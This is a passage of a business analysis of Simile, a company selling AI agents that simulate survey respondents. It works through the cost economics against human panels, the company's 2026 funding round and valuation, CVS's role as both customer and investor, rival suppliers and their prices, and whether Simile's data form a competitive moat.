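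- recruiting and interviewing one person for an agent costs $100 (the founders paid their participants $60 for the first session alone)
- getting one person to answer an ordinary survey costs $10
- each study with agents costs $500 to run

Building 1,000 agents then costs $100,000, and surveying 1,000 people costs $10,000 each time. Each study with agents saves $9,500, so the agents become cheaper overall by the eleventh study.

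| Situation | Studies before the data go out of date | Total cost with agents | Total cost with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client, data good for a year | 20 | $110,000 | $200,000 |
| The same client, data good for six months | 10 | $105,000 | $100,000 |
| One client wants a new group for a single project | 3 | $101,500 | $30,000 |
| Five clients share a panel and run five studies each | 25 | $112,500 | $250,000 |

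Shared panels are the best business for Simile, and rare groups that only one client wants are the worst, unless that client pays for recruitment. Shorter interviews would also help a lot by reducing the cost of building each agent. If Simile could build an agent for $30, using agents would be cheaper from the fourth study onward. This may be one reason it is training an AI interviewer to learn more in less time.

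Simile collects data from tens of thousands of people a week, so it probably already spends far less than $100 on most of them. At $100 each, 20,000 people a week would cost $104 million a year, slightly more than Simile raised in February. Most participants probably answer something much shorter than a life-story interview.

The table assumes that agents' answers are as good as people's. The Columbia team's agents estimated average answers about as accurately as asking ten people would. At these prices, asking ten people costs $100, so using agents of that quality to estimate averages would never pay for itself. Simile's agents would have to be more accurate, or clients would have to value them for another reason, such as getting answers within minutes.

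A client's savings also depend on how often it checks the agents by repeating their studies with people. Suppose a subscription costs $150,000 a year and a human study costs $30,000, which is within the range Fishdog gives for surveys. If agents replace people completely, the subscription breaks even at five studies a year. If the client repeats half of its simulated studies with people, it needs ten, and if it repeats four out of five, it needs 25. A client that uses agents only to prepare human studies, as Gallup does, saves nothing on fieldwork, so the subscription has to justify its price by making those studies better.

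### The July 2026 round

Simile announced its second funding round on 30 July 2026, raising slightly more than $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion. The investment firm Greenoaks led the round. Turing Post says the valuation is "post-money", meaning it includes the new cash, so the new shares make up about a tenth of the company. The $300 million reported in some October headlines is the total of Simile's two rounds.

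Simile said in its announcement that the $200 million it raised would help it develop its confidence model, which is meant to predict each simulation's accuracy (PYMNTS, *Simile Raises $200 Million for AI Digital Twin Service*). A trade press article, *Funds and Two Billion Valuation for Simile* (Thomas, 2026), lists the confidence model alongside the behavioral model as something Simile already offers. Perhaps clients have an early version. Simile also plans to hire more researchers, engineers, designers and operators.

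The figures on Simile's growth come from the company and its investors. On the day of the announcement, Bain Capital Ventures wrote that in the five months since its launch Simile had:

- increased its revenue fivefold
- run tens of millions of simulations for very large companies
- grown to more than 50 people

Fivefold growth in five months is about 38 percent a month, but neither Simile nor its investors gave the starting figure. Revenue could have risen from an annual rate of $400,000 to $2 million, or from $4 million to $20 million. A valuation of $2 billion would be 1,000 times annual revenue in the first case and 100 times in the second.

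It is also unclear how many customers the growth came from. A company with a few small trials can multiply its revenue by signing one big client, and Palazzolo reports that some AI start-ups have impressed investors with growth that came mostly from one or two large customers. The number of simulations doesn't show how many customers there are, because clients can ask as many questions as they like without paying more.

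Investors valued Simile in July on the expectation that it would become much larger. If they eventually value it at ten times its revenue, it will need revenue of $200 million a year to be worth as much as it was then. That would take 800 clients at $250,000 each, or 100 clients at $2 million each. Simile will have to sell to many companies much smaller than CVS if Gales's estimate is right, but a hundred or so of the world's largest companies could be enough if the podcast host was right.

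### A customer that is also an investor

CVS Health Ventures, the investment arm of CVS Health, took part in the July round. Thomas lists it as a repeat investor. Latham & Watkins doesn't name it among the February investors, but that list ends with "and others", so it may have invested then too.

By July, CVS had used the agents for at least nine months and had seen accuracy tests that outsiders haven't. It probably would not have invested again if its own researchers had found the agents useless.

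But once CVS owns shares, its praise is weaker evidence. Favorable interviews and awards help Simile find customers and raise money, which makes those shares more valuable. Investment can also make revenue look stronger than it is. The actual amounts aren't public, but suppose CVS Health Ventures invested $10 million and CVS paid $2 million a year for its subscription. Simile would count the $2 million as revenue each year, even though the investment would cover five years of payments.

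The financial incentive is probably small for CVS as a whole, because one percent of Simile is worth about $20 million and CVS has hundreds of billions of dollars in annual sales. The managers who chose the product and publicly promoted it may have a stronger reason to defend it, and they would have that reason even if CVS owned no shares.

Renewals would be better evidence than testimonials, especially renewals by customers without a stake in Simile. CVS rolled out the agents in October 2025, so a one-year contract would have come up for renewal in October 2026. Park still named CVS as a customer that month. Customers who signed one-year contracts around the February launch will decide in early 2027 whether to renew.

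### Rivals

Aaru, Simile's best-known rival, builds agents from demographic data and records of what people do, such as credit card purchases and food-delivery orders. Its co-founder Ned Koh argues that training agents on surveys copies the mistakes people make when describing themselves. "People lie," he tells Roytburg (2026) in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*. Simile uses transaction records too, along with data on where people go. But its agents represent individuals who agreed to take part, whereas Aaru assembles statistically representative populations.

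Aaru asks a potential client for the questions and sample from an old survey, reruns the survey with agents without seeing the results, and lets the client compare the agents' answers with the original results. This is a good way to sell because it shows how well the agents do on the client's own subjects. Simile's customers could ask for the same test.

Koh's main example is a global wealth study by the accounting firm EY, which spent six months surveying 3,600 people in 30 countries. He says 82 percent of them expected to keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died, while only 20 to 30 percent of people actually do. Aaru's simulation produced a figure of about 40 percent. That was much closer to the real rate than the survey was, but still at least 10 points too high, and Koh picked this question from a long study. Huxiu cites the same study as a success because Aaru's results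 closely matched the original survey. Both accounts can be true if they refer to different questions. But if a supplier counts agreement with a survey as accuracy, and disagreement as correcting people's lies, almost any result will look good. A client should decide before the test which outcome would count as a failure.

Aaru's election record is mixed. Its forecast for New York's mayoral primary came within 2,000 votes of the final count, according to Roytburg, but Huxiu reports that Aaru got the 2024 US presidential election wrong. Aaru also found that it couldn't accurately simulate individual public figures such as Donald Trump and Jerome Powell, even with decades of their statements. That is a bad sign for Simile's earnings-call product, which has to predict what particular analysts will ask.

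The table compares several suppliers. All the prices come from Fishdog, which has an interest in making its own look attractive.

| Supplier | Who answers | Price | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simile | Agents of recruited people, built from interviews, surveys and behavior | Guess: $100,000–250,000 or more a year | The founders' academic studies; the company's claim of 85–99% accuracy |
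| Aaru | Agents built from purchase and demographic records | Guess: $100,000 or more a year | Blind reruns of clients' old surveys; election forecasts |
| FishDog | More than 300,000 AI personas | $50,000–75,000 a year | Its own claim of 92% "validation" across more than 50 studies |
| Synthetic Users | AI personas | $2–27 per simulated respondent | None in Fishdog's comparison |
| Artificial Societies | AI personas | Free version; paid plans from $40 a month | None in Fishdog's comparison |
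| Traditional research firms | Real people | $20,000–80,000 per survey | Real answers, though people may not do what they say |

The Star also names Helm and Rehearsals as competitors. Listen Labs competes for the same budgets but uses AI to interview real people. If AI makes interviewing people much cheaper, using agents instead will save clients less money.

Established research firms could become stronger rivals than most start-ups, because they already have panels and years of answers. Bain & Company has shown that a firm can build agents from its past survey respondents. Large companies may also build their own agents. PYMNTS reports that U.S. Bank uses synthetic audiences to test messages before launching campaigns. A bank with good customer records and a general AI model may decide it doesn't need Simile for simple questions.

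Aaru's finances give a rough idea of how investors value this industry. It raised money in December 2025 at a headline valuation of $1 billion, when its annual recurring revenue was still below $10 million. Some investors paid a lower price per share, so the average valuation was below $1 billion. Investors were paying for expected growth, and they may have done the same with Simile.

### Does it replace research budgets or create new spending?

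Park told Latent Space that market research is a $100 billion industry, but he thinks Simile's market could be larger because he wants simulation to inform every decision people make about other people. He said the best way to introduce a technology is to replace an existing budget or make something more efficient. In the long term, he expects most of the value to come from better decisions that save or earn clients hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

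Simile could replace traditional market research. It promises to be faster and cheaper, and Park told Sequoia Capital that its customers are used to working with polling and panel companies. But lower prices would also shrink the market it takes over. If agents did a fifth of all market research at a tenth of the price, the whole simulation industry would earn $2 billion a year, and Simile would need a tenth of that to reach $200 million.

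Park says demand comes from familiar uses, but its scale surprises him. Simile could attract new spending because companies make most decisions without asking customers. Nobody would commission a $30,000 survey to choose between two wordings of an email, but a team with a subscription can ask agents the same morning. But an answer that isn't worth $30,000 may be worth only a few dollars, and a company could save the money by choosing a wording itself.

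The claim about better decisions is also much harder to test than the claim about cheaper research. A client knows what it used to spend on surveys, but it can't see how a product would have sold if the client had chosen differently. A company that launches many products could simulate a random half of them before launch and compare the two halves' profits. No Simile customer has published such a comparison.

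Both sources of revenue seem plausible so far. The buyers at CVS and Wealthfront run research departments, so Simile may be taking money that once went to human studies. The executives who praise it at Suntory and Itaú work in digital technology and design, so their money may come from other budgets. Later products would depend more on new spending. Park plans "dynamic simulations" in which agents use a product over a week, and he told Sequoia Capital that a single simulation of a major social problem might one day cost $100 million, which is more than an ordinary market research budget would cover.

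### Can its data keep competitors out?

Much of the research behind Simile is public. Turing Post says the founders' papers read almost like a product roadmap, from simulated online communities to agents modeled on real people to models trained on experiments. The founders have published the code for their study of 1,052 people and the data and models from the 210 experiments. A competent rival can reproduce the basic method with a general-purpose model.

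Park answers that the method needs data a general model doesn't have. The Latent Space hosts asked him about a Tencent project that created a billion personas without interviewing anyone. He said this approach would have solved simulation if models already contained the right statistics about people, but Simile hasn't found that they do. The founders' study partly supports him, because the extra data improved predictions of attitudes but not of choices in economic games.

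That shows the data are useful, but a rival could collect similar data. Simile recruits through outside vendors, which presumably serve other companies too, and neither Simile nor Gallup has said their partnership is exclusive. At a hypothetical price of $100 a person, interviewing 100,000 people would cost $10 million, a twentieth of what Simile raised in July. Park says transaction data are the most commonly available kind of behavioral data. Interviews also become outdated, so a rival that starts two years later doesn't have to match everything Simile has collected.

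Simile's experiments may be harder to copy, since each one takes skill to design. Clients who have adjusted their agents with their own records may also be reluctant to start again with another company.

Simile's most valuable data could eventually be a record of its past simulations and what happened afterwards. Simile needs this record to train its confidence model, and a competitor can't buy several years of checked forecasts from a recruitment firm. But Simile has been selling its product for only about a year, and it learns whether a forecast was right only if the client checks what happened and shares the result.
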